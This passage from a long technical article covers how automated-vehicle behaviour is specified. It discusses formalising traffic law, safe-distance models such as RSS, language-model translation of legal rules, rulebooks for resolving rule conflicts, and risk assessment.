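If both cars travel at the same speed and brake equally hard, their braking distances cancel out, leaving only the distance covered during the reaction time. If the front car can brake harder than the rear car, the difference between their braking distances matters more as the road gets more slippery.

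The law states none of these values. In their legal analysis, Rizaldi and colleagues found that the safe distance varies with the road surface and the speed of both cars. The same sentence of law can therefore give a safe distance of 9 m or 68 m, depending on the values the engineer enters. Subtracting the front car's braking distance is also an interpretation. If the front car hit a stationary lorry and stopped instantly, a rear car that reacts in 1 s and brakes at 6 m/s² would need 105 m.

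The formula can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to the law. It compares only where the two cars stop, and they may collide before then. Suppose the rear car drives at 30 m/s, reacts after 1 s and brakes at 8 m/s², while a heavily loaded vehicle ahead slows from 25 m/s at only 3 m/s². The formula gives about −18 m, which would allow any gap. But the gap shrinks by about 13 m before the two speeds match, so the rear car would crash if it started 10 m behind.

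Rizaldi and colleagues distinguished five cases, according to where the rear car would stop, and used a different expression for the distance where necessary. They wrote the analysis in Isabelle, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof, and proved that their checker approves exactly those gaps that avoid a collision. The proof holds for whatever braking and reaction times the engineer enters, but it cannot show that these values are realistic or that a court would accept them.

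### From the motorway to the intersection

Attempts to write law as logic are older than automated driving. In 1986, researchers turned the British Nationality Act into a program in Prolog, a programming language made of facts and if-then rules. In 2015, Rizaldi and Althoff formalised parts of the 1968 UN convention on road traffic. Two years later, they and their colleagues formalised German rules on overtaking, this time with lawyers from the University of Würzburg.

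The team divided the work into codification, which is writing a rule's structure in logic, and concretisation, which is defining terms such as "overtaking" or "safe distance" in measurable quantities. Concretisation was harder. For example, the law forbids drivers from endangering anyone behind them when moving out to overtake, but German courts have allowed drivers to make the following car slow down if it can do so safely. The team therefore defined "not endangering" as keeping a safe distance from the car behind.

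The overtaking driver must also return to the right-hand lane "as soon as possible". Rizaldi and colleagues read this as requiring the car to start merging exactly when it has enough room. In a simulated test, the automated car had enough room before it began to merge, and so broke the rule. It passed when the researchers weakened the rule to "merge only if there is enough room". But the weaker version would let the car stay in the fast lane indefinitely, which the law forbids. A time limit would fit the law better, and the researchers mention signal temporal logic as a way to add one.

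In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (2020), Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues wrote a set of German motorway rules in metric temporal logic. They extracted the rules from legal sources, restated them precisely in ordinary language so that lawyers could check them, and defined the measurable terms before writing the formulas. Their safe-distance rule gives the automated car three seconds to restore the gap after another car cuts in. Without this exception, other drivers could put the automated car in breach of the rule by cutting in.

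The researchers then tested more than 2,500 vehicles, most of them from drone recordings of human drivers on German motorways. Each recording lasted several seconds.

| Formal rule | What the researchers chose | Recorded vehicles that broke it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | Reaction time 0.3 s; braking 10 m/s² (rear) and 10.5 m/s² (front) | 37.1% |
| Keep to the speed limits | Speed must also allow stopping within a 200 m field of view | 22.1% |
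| Do not brake abruptly without reason | Threshold of 2 m/s² | 5.1% |
| Do not drive faster than traffic on the left | In slow traffic, up to 20 km/h faster is allowed | 0.8% |
| Do not impede traffic | At least 54 km/h below the possible speed counts as impeding | 0.2% |
| All evaluated rules together | | 63.4% |

The figure for safe distance is striking because the values behind it are lenient. If a human driver reacts in 0.3 s and brakes at 10 m/s², as assumed, a gap of just over 11 m counts as safe when both cars are travelling at 108 km/h. With a more realistic reaction time, even more drivers would have failed. Nearly two-thirds of the drivers broke some rule within a few seconds of driving, so the share over a whole journey would presumably be higher.

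These rates could mean either that the formal rules are stricter than the law as people follow it, or that most people drive too close and too fast. For safe distance, the second seems more likely, because the formula requires little more than the gap needed to avoid a crash. An automated car that copied human drivers would then follow dangerously closely. But other cars will constantly cut in front of a car that leaves 49 m in dense traffic. Assuming a short machine reaction time reduces the required gap, which also makes the rule more practical. For this reason, Maierhofer and colleagues expect automated vehicles to obey the rules without holding up traffic.

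Several other rules were never broken, but only because nobody in the recordings stopped, turned round or had to form an emergency lane. The recordings therefore did not test whether the formulas for those rules are right.

At the German intersections that Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff studied, about 90% of the recorded vehicles obeyed the stop sign rule, but most of them never passed a stop sign and so could not have broken it. The drivers who broke the rule either rolled slowly past the line or stopped on it or just beyond it. Nearly all drivers gave way correctly when they had to.

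The intersection rules leave out pedestrians, cyclists, crossings and police officers, and assume that the car has a clear view, so they do not cover the person near the zebra crossing. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) found no comprehensive formal set of traffic rules in the literature, and Manas and colleagues still describe encoding a whole traffic code as arduous. Researchers have tended to begin with motorways, which have fewer kinds of road user and simpler rules.

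### Assumptions about other road users

The safe-distance formula depends on how hard the front car can brake, which the car behind can't measure. Any rule of this kind relies on assumptions about what other people might do. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, built a safety model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) from such assumptions.

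RSS is meant to guarantee that an automated car never causes an accident, though the car may still be involved in one. *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) describes the model's four parts: a safe distance, a dangerous situation when the distance is any shorter, a proper response to that situation, and responsibility for a collision, which falls on whoever failed to carry out the response.

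The safe distance for one car following another is more cautious than the formula above:

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max)

Here *ρ* is the rear car's response time, *a* its maximum acceleration, *b_min* the minimum braking it will apply once it responds, and *b_max* the front car's maximum braking. The model assumes that the rear car accelerates at *a* until it responds and then brakes at only *b_min*, while the front car brakes at *b_max*. Because RSS assumes this worst case, the car does not need to predict what the other driver intends.

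*Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) calculates a safe following distance using a response time of 0.6 s, acceleration of 5 m/s², and braking of 6 and 8 m/s². At 30 m/s (108 km/h), the formula gives about 53 m. The researchers chose 6 m/s² so that the distance would roughly match a rule of thumb that German drivers already accept, half the speedometer reading in metres, which gives 54 m at that speed. This is a reasonable way to set a parameter, but it means that the formula gives no independent support for the rule of thumb.

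The model treats oncoming traffic differently. If two cars approach each other in the same lane, both share responsibility for avoiding a crash, and the safe distance allows for the worst behaviour of both during their response times. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) examined RSS with formal proof methods and stated theorems for both directions of travel. According to Mobileye's *responsibility sensitive safety* page, the car may also cross a lane line to avoid a crash if this causes no other crash. This gives avoiding a crash priority over staying in the lane.

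All these guarantees depend on the model's assumptions. If the front car brakes at 9 m/s² instead of the assumed 8, it stops 6 m earlier from 30 m/s, and in the worst case the rear car hits it despite doing everything the model requires. Hekmatnejad, Yaghoubi and colleagues (2019) wrote RSS in signal temporal logic as pairs of assumptions and guarantees, so that engineers could test whether the assumptions hold for a real vehicle in different weather and traffic. It is right to focus on the assumptions because they are more doubtful than the mathematics.

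Maierhofer and colleagues object that RSS has no legal basis because it was not derived from any national law. A car could keep every RSS distance and still drive through a red light on an empty road. RSS fits better as a global rule against collisions, like the one specified separately from the annotated maps.

The engineering association IEEE has a standard for assumptions of this kind, IEEE 2846-2022. According to Salem and colleagues, it defines a minimum set of assumptions about how other road users move that any safety-related model has to consider. It leaves further refinement to regulators or manufacturers, and does not specify how the operational design domain and the car's intended behaviour affect which assumptions are necessary.

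The assumed speed matters for the pedestrian who stands away from the crossing, 2 m from the car's path. If the developer assumes a walking speed of at most 1.4 m/s, the car has 1.4 s before the person is in its way. A child who runs at 3 m/s gets there in less than 0.7 s. At 40 km/h, the car covers 16 m in the first case and about 7 m in the second. The developer's assumption therefore largely determines how slowly the car has to pass people on the pavement, and the standard at least obliges developers to notice that they are making this assumption.

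### Structured natural language as a half-way form

Few lawyers can read metric temporal logic. *Structured Natural Language for expressing Rules of the Road* (Irvine, Bruto da Costa and colleagues, 2023) proposes a form of English strict enough to be translated into logic later. Each rule links a cause to an effect in the form "IF something is the case, you MUST or MUST NOT do something, UNLESS an exception applies". The terms come from standard vocabularies for operating conditions and behaviour, so that a program can match rules with test scenarios.

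An invented rule for the British zebra crossing might read: "IF Pedestrian Crossing is ahead AND distance of Pedestrian to Kerb is less than 1m you MUST: Give way." A lawyer can dispute the one-metre threshold without knowing formal logic, and a programmer can convert the sentence with little guesswork.

A rule can follow this structure and still be vague. "Distance to junction is sufficient" fits the structure as well as "distance to junction is greater than 10m", but only the second can be tested. Irvine and colleagues also warn that any duty to "be aware that" something is the case is untestable, because nobody can check what a system is aware of. The structure is useful here because it makes the vague parts easy to find.

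Their worked examples show that meaning can shift even in this readable form. Rule 236 of the Highway Code forbids fog lights unless visibility is seriously reduced. The structured version forbids them only if fog is present and visibility is not seriously reduced, so it no longer forbids them on a clear night. It also requires drivers to switch them on when fog seriously reduces visibility, although the original text quoted by Irvine and colleagues only allows this. The original overtaking rule says drivers "should" make sure the road is clear, but the structured version says they MUST. The language has no word for "should", so the guidance now reads like a legal duty.

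These changes are easy to see when the two texts are side by side, but a reviewer would be more likely to miss them in a formula with a dozen symbols. That is a good reason to write the half-way form before the formula.

### Translation by language models

Translating a traffic code by hand takes experts a long time, and they have to do it again when the law changes. Language models could do much of the drafting. Two groups published experiments on this in 2026, one on Chinese law and the other on German court decisions.

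Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, sought to identify which provisions apply in a given scenario and what they require. A language model that only searches legal texts tends to match keywords, so it might return a general speed limit for a question about roadworks. The researchers therefore built a hierarchy of 227 scenario tags, such as "T-intersection", and divided four Chinese traffic laws and a national standard into 310 provisions. People labelled each provision with the applicable tags.

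They then trained a short string of numbers, called an anchor, for each tag. Given the text of a provision and an anchor, the model Qwen3-8B answers yes or no to whether the provision describes a scenario with that tag. For a new scenario, a program retrieves every provision whose tags are all present in the scenario, and the model sorts the contents into what the car must do and what it must not do.

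The test data consisted of 5,897 Chinese traffic scenarios. Many contained the same legally relevant features, so the researchers reduced them to 896 combinations of tags and wrote the correct requirements for each by hand. They compared their method with the same model used without help, with additional training on the legal texts, and with ordinary document search. The scores below run from 0 to 1, and both missing and superfluous answers lower them.

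| Task | Best baseline | Method with anchors |
|---|---|---|
| Matching provisions to scenario tags | 0.513 | 0.804 |
| Deriving what the car must do | 0.364 | 0.733 |
| Deriving what the car must not do | 0.390 | 0.772 |

Jian and colleagues report these gains as 29.1%, 36.9% and 38.2%, but the figures are differences in points. The second and third scores roughly doubled relative to the baselines.

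The remaining errors are serious for a behaviour specification. On average, the method found about 95% of the correct tags, but nearly a quarter of the tags it assigned were wrong. Because the program retrieves a provision only if the scenario has all of the provision's tags, one surplus tag on a provision can make the program miss a duty. The scores for the requirements measure how many words match the human version, so a sentence with the wrong distance would score nearly as well as the correct one.

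The researchers also used their rules to monitor 20 automated driving systems at a national competition in China, which combined real roads with virtual traffic. More than half of the systems failed to yield properly to road users with priority, including pedestrians at marked crossings, and 85% crossed or straddled lane markings illegally. Experts confirmed the violations the monitor reported. These findings are probably the study's most useful result, because they show that even an imperfect set of machine-readable rules can reveal faults in how real systems drive.

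Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, asked a model to write the logic itself. They tested this on 20 rules that German courts had derived from the solid white line on the road. Under one of these rules, a driver may not begin to overtake if the lane is too narrow to do so without crossing the line.

A single prompt led GPT-4.1 through four stages. The model first identified who must do what and under which conditions, then described the scene, including facts the rule leaves implicit. It then translated both into Prolog and, finally, presented the result with a short explanation. The two baselines used the same model with 19 worked examples instead of the stages. One started from ordinary English, and the other from a more regular form of English similar to the structured language above.

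The four-stage prompt translated 15 of the 20 rules correctly, compared with 12 for the baseline that worked from ordinary English and 11 for the one that worked from the more regular form. With so few rules, a lead of three is weak evidence that the stages help. All three methods got the narrow-lane rule wrong because they failed to link the lane's width to the ban on overtaking. The four-stage prompt also failed on a rule against crossing an edge line to park on the verge, which both baselines got right. In another rule, the ordinary-English baseline turned "straight ahead or left" into "straight ahead and left".

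Some problems would remain even if every translation were faithful. The model wrote terms such as "safe distance" into the program without giving them a value. Standard Prolog has no temporal operators, so "stop until the light turns green" tended to become a permanent ban. Zin and colleagues conclude that people still have to check whether the result is legally sound. The model saves drafting time but not much reviewing time, because a wrong rule looks as tidy as a correct one and reviewers have to check all 20 rules to find the five errors.

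Both groups used models much weaker than the best ones of late 2026, and a current model would probably make fewer mistakes with "and" and "or". But no model can extract a reaction time from a law that doesn't contain one. If it outputs 0.3 s anyway, that number enters the formal rule unnoticed, although an engineer should have chosen it.

*SanDRA* uses a language model to propose what the car should do next, then checks the proposal against formal rules, including the one on safe distance. It keeps the rules out of the prompt because the model might interpret them ambiguously. The check can stop a mistake by the model from affecting how the car drives, provided that the formal rule is correct.

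### Whether a formula hides the interpretation

Salem and colleagues object to translating traffic law directly into formulas, whoever does it. The law is often deliberately vague, so the translator has to choose meanings and numbers, and the finished formula does not mark them as choices, as with "near" at the crossing. A safety engineer who reads "0.3 s" cannot tell whether it came from a court, a laboratory or a guess. Salem and colleagues argue that such a catalogue of rules does not provide the traceability that ISO 21448 requires. German legal scholars' doubts about formalising law also apply to these formulas.

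Maierhofer and colleagues argue that traffic rules are vague because courts must be able to decide cases with little evidence. An automated vehicle records its surroundings, so they think a court could apply a precise rule to it. This is true of some rules, since good data can settle how large the gap between vehicles was. But a court still has to weigh the circumstances, and a recording of a 30 m gap doesn't settle whether 30 m was enough on ice.

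The reply to the complaint about hidden assumptions is stronger, because a formula can at least be read and its parameters changed. Maierhofer and colleagues list the legal sources for each motorway rule, restate the rule in words for lawyers and publish their chosen values in a table. Anyone who thinks 0.3 s is too short can change it to 1 s and see how the results change. This is impossible with a car that learned its following distance from recordings of human drivers, because nobody wrote that distance down.

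Their table nevertheless supports part of the criticism. It lists the values as "user-defined" without justifying any of them, and its legal references cover only the rules. Each number still needs a record, like the one the term "near" needed at the crossing. For the reaction time, the record might cite braking tests of the actual vehicle and exclude driving with a partly blocked sensor. Engineers can keep such a record when they use temporal logic, so the criticism applies more to how researchers have documented their formulas than to the formulas themselves.

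The legal validity of a formula remains in doubt because it does not bind a court. A judge may decide that 11 m at 108 km/h was too close, regardless of what the theorem prover established. The developer then has to correct the value and check every recorded and simulated drive again, but the formula makes this quick.

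## Deciding which rule gives way when rules conflict

A delivery van has stopped half on the pavement of a German town street, and a cyclist is standing beside it, talking to the driver. The lane has 2.4 m free between the cyclist and the solid centre line. An automated car, 2 m wide including its mirrors, approaches from behind. The oncoming lane is empty.

The car can wait until the conversation ends, which holds up its passengers and everyone behind. It can cross the solid line, which German law forbids. Or it can stay in its lane and squeeze past the cyclist with 40 cm to spare, although the developer requires 1.5 m, the legal minimum for overtaking a cyclist in a German town. If these rules are written in temporal logic, a monitor can identify which ones each option violates, but someone still has to decide which violation is the most acceptable.

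### How a rulebook ranks the options

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes the method that the developer nuTonomy used for its self-driving cars. Each rule is a score that is zero if the car complies and rises with the severity of the violation. A rulebook ranks a set of these rules by priority but may leave some pairs unranked.

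Option *x* is at least as good as option *y* if, for every rule that *x* violates more than *y* does, there is a higher-ranked rule that *x* violates less. In symbols, where r(x) is the degree to which *x* violates rule r, whenever r(x) > r(y), some rule r′ above r has r′(x) < r′(y). If the rules form a single list, the highest-ranked rule on which two options differ determines which is better, just as the first differing letter determines the alphabetical order of two words.

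Here are invented scores for the van, assuming the conversation lasts two minutes.

| Rule | Wait | Cross the line | Squeeze past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearance: metres short of 1.5 m from the cyclist | 0 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Solid line: metres over the line | 0 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Progress: seconds of delay | 120 | 5 | 10 |

If the developer ranks clearance first, the line second and progress third, the clearance rule eliminates squeezing past and the line rule eliminates crossing, so the car waits. If progress ranks above the line, the car crosses. If the developer ranks clearance first but leaves the other two unranked, waiting and crossing are both better than squeezing past, but the rulebook doesn't determine which of the two the car should do.

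Censi and colleagues saw the same effect when their planning software had to pass a stationary vehicle. The planned path stayed in the lane and passed too close to the vehicle when lane keeping ranked above clearance, but crossed the lane boundary when the ranking was reversed.

Scoring violations needs as much thought as ranking the rules. If any speed above the limit scores 1, a car that has to exceed it briefly gets the same score however fast it goes. Censi and colleagues therefore suggest scoring speeding by its duration, or by both its duration and the amount over the limit. For collisions with people, they suggest using the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that can't avoid a collision still brakes as hard as it can.

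One of their examples is harder to accept. They gave avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault priority over avoiding those caused by someone else. In a simulated emergency, a car driving at 9.5 m/s suddenly had a vehicle about 12 m ahead in each lane, both moving towards it. When all collisions were ranked equally, the car swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path left more room to brake. When fault was ranked first, the car stayed in its lane and hit the wrong-way vehicle at a higher speed. This order protects the manufacturer from liability but leads to a harder crash, and it is difficult to see why the people in either vehicle should agree to it.

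Censi and colleagues proved that developers can rank a previously unranked pair of rules, merge rules of equal rank or add a rule at the bottom of a rulebook without reversing any existing preference. An authority could therefore set the higher-ranked rules and leave manufacturers to fill in the rest. nuTonomy's working rulebook had about 15 rules. The researchers estimated that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules, including one against scaring farm animals, in about a dozen ranked groups.

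### A specification that makes the car stop for ever

*Safety of the Intended Driving Behavior Using Rulebooks* (Collin, Bilka and colleagues, 2021) fits rulebooks into the process of ISO/PAS 21448, the forerunner of ISO 21448. Its example has three rules, from highest to lowest priority: keep clear of objects, stay in the lane, and reach the goal in zero time. No car can satisfy the last rule, but it makes a quicker route preferable if the options are otherwise equal.

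Collin and colleagues tried the rules on a car parked beside a double line. In a wide lane, the best option was to move left within the lane and pass. In a narrow lane, passing would have broken either the clearance rule or the lane rule, so the best option was to stop behind the parked car indefinitely. They call this a logical consequence of the order of the rules. If the developer doesn't want this behaviour, they suggest making the required clearance depend on speed, so that the automated vehicle can pass slowly. That would not help with the van unless the developer accepted a clearance of 40 cm at walking pace, and few cyclists would accept that.

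In this example, the method let the team find the problem on paper, before anyone had programmed a car, and trace it to the order of the rules rather than the planning software. Collin and colleagues also want every score to depend only on what an outside observer could measure, so that testers can apply the same rulebook to any vehicle.

They also make the larger claim that a single ordering of the rules can cover every scenario, including unforeseen ones, so developers don't have to specify behaviour case by case. This would save a lot of work, but only if people's priorities stay the same across scenarios.

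### The Reasonable Crowd study

Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021) tested a rulebook against people's judgements in *The Reasonable Crowd*. They recruited 65 people online through Amazon Mechanical Turk, who each reported having driven more than 20,000 miles in North America. Participants watched pairs of simulated videos in which a car drove through the same scenario in two ways, and picked the drive they found more reasonable. They made 40,560 judgements on 1,682 pairs across 92 scenarios.

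Experts had written a rulebook of 14 rules without seeing these data. The rulebook left 118 pairs unranked. On the rest, its rankings matched the crowd's overall preference 78.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The median participant agreed with that preference 84.1% of the time, so no model could be expected to come near 100%.

Helou and colleagues then trained a small decision tree on the data to handle the unranked pairs. They compared the combination with models that learned everything from the data, including logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum of the rule violations.

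| Model | Agreement on all pairs | On the most disputed pairs | On the clearest pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest (hard to interpret) | 82.3% | 60.9% | 93.3% |
| Logistic regression (weighted sum) | 79.1% | 54.3% | 90.4% |
| Rulebook plus decision tree | 78.4% | 57.4% | 86.8% |
| Decision tree alone | 76.4% | 56.5% | 86.4% |

The rulebook did about as well as the weighted sum, although it had learned almost nothing from the participants' answers. In one pair, the car hit either a pedestrian or another vehicle, and 29 of 34 participants thought hitting the vehicle was more reasonable. The weighted sum and the random forest both made the disturbing error of ranking the collision with the pedestrian as more reasonable. The rulebook could not make this error because avoiding collisions with pedestrians was its highest priority.

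In another pair, the car could either pass far too close to a vehicle on its right or stray slightly onto the wrong side of the road. The experts had ranked staying on the correct side of the road above clearance, so the close pass ranked higher under the rulebook. All 14 participants who saw the pair disagreed, which suggests that people care how large each violation is as well as which rule it breaks. The choice is nearly the same as the one between squeezing past the cyclist and crossing the line.

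The study cannot settle the cyclist's case, because its scenarios contained no bicycles. They also had no traffic lights or stop signs, the weather was always sunny, and other road users didn't react to the car. Helou and colleagues admit that viewers find speed and comfort hard to judge in a simulation. Most of the researchers worked at Motional, the company that grew out of the same business as nuTonomy, so the method still needs testing by people with no stake in it.

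### Orders that change with the situation

More recently, researchers have questioned whether a single order is enough. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) collects 19 rules, which have more than 10³⁵ possible orders. It sorts them into seven groups, such as safety-critical rules, road compliance and passenger comfort, so that a developer only has to rank the groups. Its default order agreed with the Reasonable Crowd data 80.9% of the time.

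Choosing a separate rule order for each scenario raised agreement to between 85% and 86%. The researchers kept safety-critical rules at the top and rearranged only the groups below. In one scenario, pedestrians walked up close to the car. The default order made the car swerve to restore its clearance, but most people put predictable driving ahead of clearance and wanted the car to hold its course, because the pedestrians had caused the problem.

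The gain is less impressive than it sounds, because Chang and colleagues fitted each order to people's answers for that scenario, so it could hardly do worse than the default. We can infer little from it about streets that nobody has rated, and they describe learning such preferences reliably from data as an open problem. They also found that the results depend on how a rule is defined. When they applied the rule about the correct side of the road only to the centre of the car instead of its whole outline, 69 of the rulebook's preferences changed and agreement fell by two points. Under that definition, a car 1.1 m over the line beside the van would still only just violate the rule.

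Even the order of the lower-ranked criteria can matter. *Safety-Oriented Trajectory Ranking from BEV Perception Outputs* (2026) ranks paths seen from above by a safety-oriented score, then by how close to the target they end, then by length. This order matched 84.9% of 146 votes. Swapping the last two criteria reduced the figure to 72.6%, although the drop came from only two scenarios.

Some researchers still use fixed lists. *DriveCombo* (2026), a set of test questions for AI models, resolves conflicts by putting pedestrian safety first, followed by emergency vehicles, instructions from people on site, traffic lights, signs and road markings. Defensive driving comes near the end, and emergency exceptions come last. The list doesn't mention cyclists. If leaving them room counts as defensive driving, it ranks below road markings, so a car following the list would squeeze past a cyclist rather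 than cross a solid line. Putting exceptions last is also odd, since they are useful only if they override other rules.

At the other extreme, *DriveJudge* (2026) uses a vision-language model to select the relevant rules in each scene before scoring the car. This copes better with unusual situations, but nobody writes down the priorities in advance, so a reviewer cannot challenge them before the car drives. Listing the conditions under which the order changes would be more traceable, because a safety engineer could check each condition as an assumption. For example, Chang and colleagues suggest that progress may rank above road compliance for an ambulance on duty, and that keeping a distance may move up the order for a car with weakened brakes.

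Planning further ahead can prevent some conflicts. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that a car may obey every rule over the next few seconds and still drive into a position from which it must break one. A car that detects the van from a distance could turn onto another road before reaching it, or at least stop far enough back to let others turn round.

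### Weighted costs and their opposite failure

Many planning programs and benchmarks don't rank the rules. They multiply each violation by a weight, add up the results and choose the option with the lowest total. Suppose the developer assigns 200 points per metre of missing clearance, 300 per metre over the line and 1 per second of delay. With the scores above, waiting gets 120 points, squeezing past 230 and crossing the line 335, so the car waits.

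If the car expects the conversation to last five minutes, waiting adds 300 penalty points, and squeezing past now has the lowest total. Each second of delay adds little, but together they outweigh the penalty for driving within 40 cm of a person. Multiplying the clearance weight by ten would prevent this, and the car would cross the line only for waits longer than about five and a half minutes. But the developer has to find weights that work for every combination of violations, and a combination they handle badly may not show up until a car encounters it.

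A strict order fails in the opposite way, because a tiny gain on the highest rule outweighs any loss on the lower ones. If clearance ranks above progress, and progress above keeping to the line, the car crosses the line to pass the cyclist. But if a car parked on the far side of the street reduces the clearance when crossing from 1.5 m to 1.45 m, waiting is 5 cm better on the highest rule. The car then waits for as long as the cyclist stays, even if that is an hour.

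Weights can reproduce a strict priority order among rules. Chang and colleagues give each rule a weight of 2ᵐ, where *m* is the number of rules below it, and add up the weights of the rules the car violates. In their four-rule example the weights are 8, 4, 1 and 1, so violating the top rule adds more to the total than violating the other three together. This works because each rule in this total counts as either kept or broken, so the total is the same whether the car is 5 cm or a metre too close.

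Helou and colleagues suggest softening a strict order by ignoring violations of a higher rule that stay below a threshold learned from data. For the cyclist, the developer could score any clearance shortfall under 10 cm as zero. This lowers the required clearance to 1.4 m, and the developer should record that change. Developers can also combine strict ranking with weighting. Censi and colleagues allow weighted sums among rules of equal rank, and *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) places every rule in a ranked class. This combination seems most sensible, with strict ranking only where hardly anyone would accept a trade-off, as between injury and punctuality, and weights for things like smoothness and speed.

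Uncertainty makes a strict order of rules harder to use. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) gives an example inspired by a crash in Romania, in which a Tesla hit an oncoming car after steering around someone who had fallen in its path. In the example, a car is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) and a group of pedestrians is walking on the pavement 25 m ahead. There is a small chance that one of them will trip or step into the road. If the probability of a collision ranks first in a strict order, any reduction in it outweighs any delay, so the car would have to crawl past every occupied pavement. The paper's framework includes both weighted sums and strict orders as special cases, so a developer can choose something in between.

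### Exceptions and rules that defeat other rules

Lawyers usually handle conflicts between rules by writing exceptions. Manas and colleagues describe a system that layers exceptions over base rules. For example, a base rule forbids crossing a solid line, and an exception lets the automated vehicle cross it with caution to pass a stalled one. A monitor can then distinguish justified violations from unjustified ones.

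An exception is easy to trace to its source, and a court can understand it. But someone has to foresee the need for it, and its wording can be as open to interpretation as that of the original rule. An exception for stalled vehicles, for example, does not cover a van whose driver has stopped to chat. French law has a broader exception. *An ontology-based approach to relax traffic regulation for autonomous vehicle assistance* (2012), which discusses a blocked lane beside a continuous line, cites a clause requiring vehicles to keep to the roadway "except in case of absolute emergency", though a parcel delivery would hardly qualify.

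Defeasible logic handles exceptions without rewriting the base rule. A defeasible rule holds unless contrary evidence defeats it. *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023) contains an application to the overtaking rules of Queensland, Australia, which combines this logic with operators for obligation, prohibition and permission. For a country that permits drivers to pass stationary vehicles, the rules for the van might be:

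- If there is a solid line, the car must not cross it.
- If a stationary vehicle blocks the lane and the road ahead is clear, the car may cross the line.
- The permission is superior to the prohibition.
- If a bend hides the road ahead, the permission does not apply.

The last entry is a defeater, which blocks a conclusion without proving the opposite, so the original prohibition stands. If nobody had stated which rule was superior, the program would draw neither conclusion, and the developer would notice the omission.

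A specification probably needs both this logic, which determines what the car is allowed to do, and a rulebook, which determines what it should do when every option is bad. If the law permits crossing the line, doing so violates nothing, and the rulebook should give it a violation score of zero. Otherwise the developer would be ranking rules to settle a conflict that the legislature has already resolved.

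### Who may authorise a violation

Under the Highway Code's exception for stationary vehicles, a car in Britain could pass the van without breaking the rules. Germany has no such general exception. If the car could continue only by breaking traffic law, Germany's 2021 law on driverless vehicles (section 1e of the Road Traffic Act) requires it to put itself into a minimal-risk condition. A committee text for the Bundestag, the German parliament, defines this as a standstill, initiated by the car or its Technical Supervision, in the safest possible place.

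Technical Supervision is a human who monitors the vehicle remotely when necessary. The car must propose a manoeuvre and supply data about the situation, and this person decides whether to approve the manoeuvre. The car must still refuse if the manoeuvre would endanger anyone. A German rulebook that ranked making progress above obeying the solid line, and let the car cross by itself, would therefore conflict with the statute, even if many people found the result reasonable.

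This procedure takes too long when a child runs into the road. In emergencies, the law of necessity can justify a violation. Under Germany's law on regulatory offences, there must be a present danger with no other way to avert it, and the interest protected must substantially outweigh the one harmed. English courts accept a similar defence to driving offences if someone faces death or serious injury. Swerving across an empty lane to save the child should qualify, but breaking a rule to avoid a two-minute wait behind a van would not.

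The necessity defence is also a poor fit for programmed decisions. Courts developed it for people acting under pressure, while a developer ranks the rules calmly and for thousands of cars. *Mind the Gaps* (2025), a study of British traffic rules, notes that a human driver can weigh the likely fine against the time saved, but an automated vehicle has no driver responsible for deciding to break a rule. In practice, whoever ranked the rules has made that decision.

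Experts interviewed for *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (Suryana, Calvert and colleagues, 2025) consistently put safety first but treated legal compliance as dependent on the context. The 18 experts, 12 from universities and 6 from industry, watched a video of an automated car behind a slow cyclist, with double yellow lines, an empty opposite lane and a passenger due at a meeting. One wanted automated vehicles to obey the law at roundabouts even where human drivers ignore it, but would let them depart from the speed limit if strict compliance increased the risk. That position is coherent, but it does not give developers the authority to act on it.

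Censi and colleagues ranked their rules, but thought that engineers should not choose the priorities for safety and liability. They wanted national or global rules to set these after a public debate. Singapore has partly done this. According to Collin and colleagues, its technical reference TR 68 advises developers to rank the rules and violate them as little as possible. Until other countries do something similar, the safest course for a developer is to allow only violations that a statute or an official supports, or that protect a person.

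For the van in Germany, the specification could require the car to wait 60 seconds and then propose crossing the line at walking pace. The statute sets no waiting period, so the developer has to justify the 60 seconds. Once the manoeuvre is approved, the car would check that the oncoming lane is still empty and the cyclist has not moved. It would also record who approved the manoeuvre and how far the car crossed the line.

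## Checking the specified behaviour against an acceptable level of risk

A car can follow every traffic rule and still drive past a row of parked vehicles too fast to stop for a child who runs out from between them. Many towns allow 50 km/h on such a street. General duties of caution probably require drivers to go slower there, but they give no figure. To choose a speed, engineers estimate the risk of the behaviour they have specified and change the specification if the risk is too high.

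On 23 January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi hit a child within two blocks of an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The crash happened during drop-off, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026). The child ran across the street from behind a double-parked SUV and had minor injuries. According to Education Week (2026), Waymo said the car had braked from about 17 mph (27 km/h) to under 6 mph (10 km/h) before contact. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* (2026) reports that investigators found no evidence of speeding or deliberate traffic violations.

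NHTSA still opened an investigation into whether the car had "exercised appropriate caution" so close to a school. It expects to examine the system's intended behaviour in school zones, so the investigation should cover the specification as well as this car's driving. The NTSB began a separate investigation so that it can recommend ways to prevent similar crashes.

### Risk as probability and severity

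Safety standards define risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. Nolte and colleagues split the probability into three factors. In the parked-car scenario, these are how often the automated car drives too fast to stop, how often it does so where someone might step out, and how likely it is that the car or the pedestrian can still avoid the collision.

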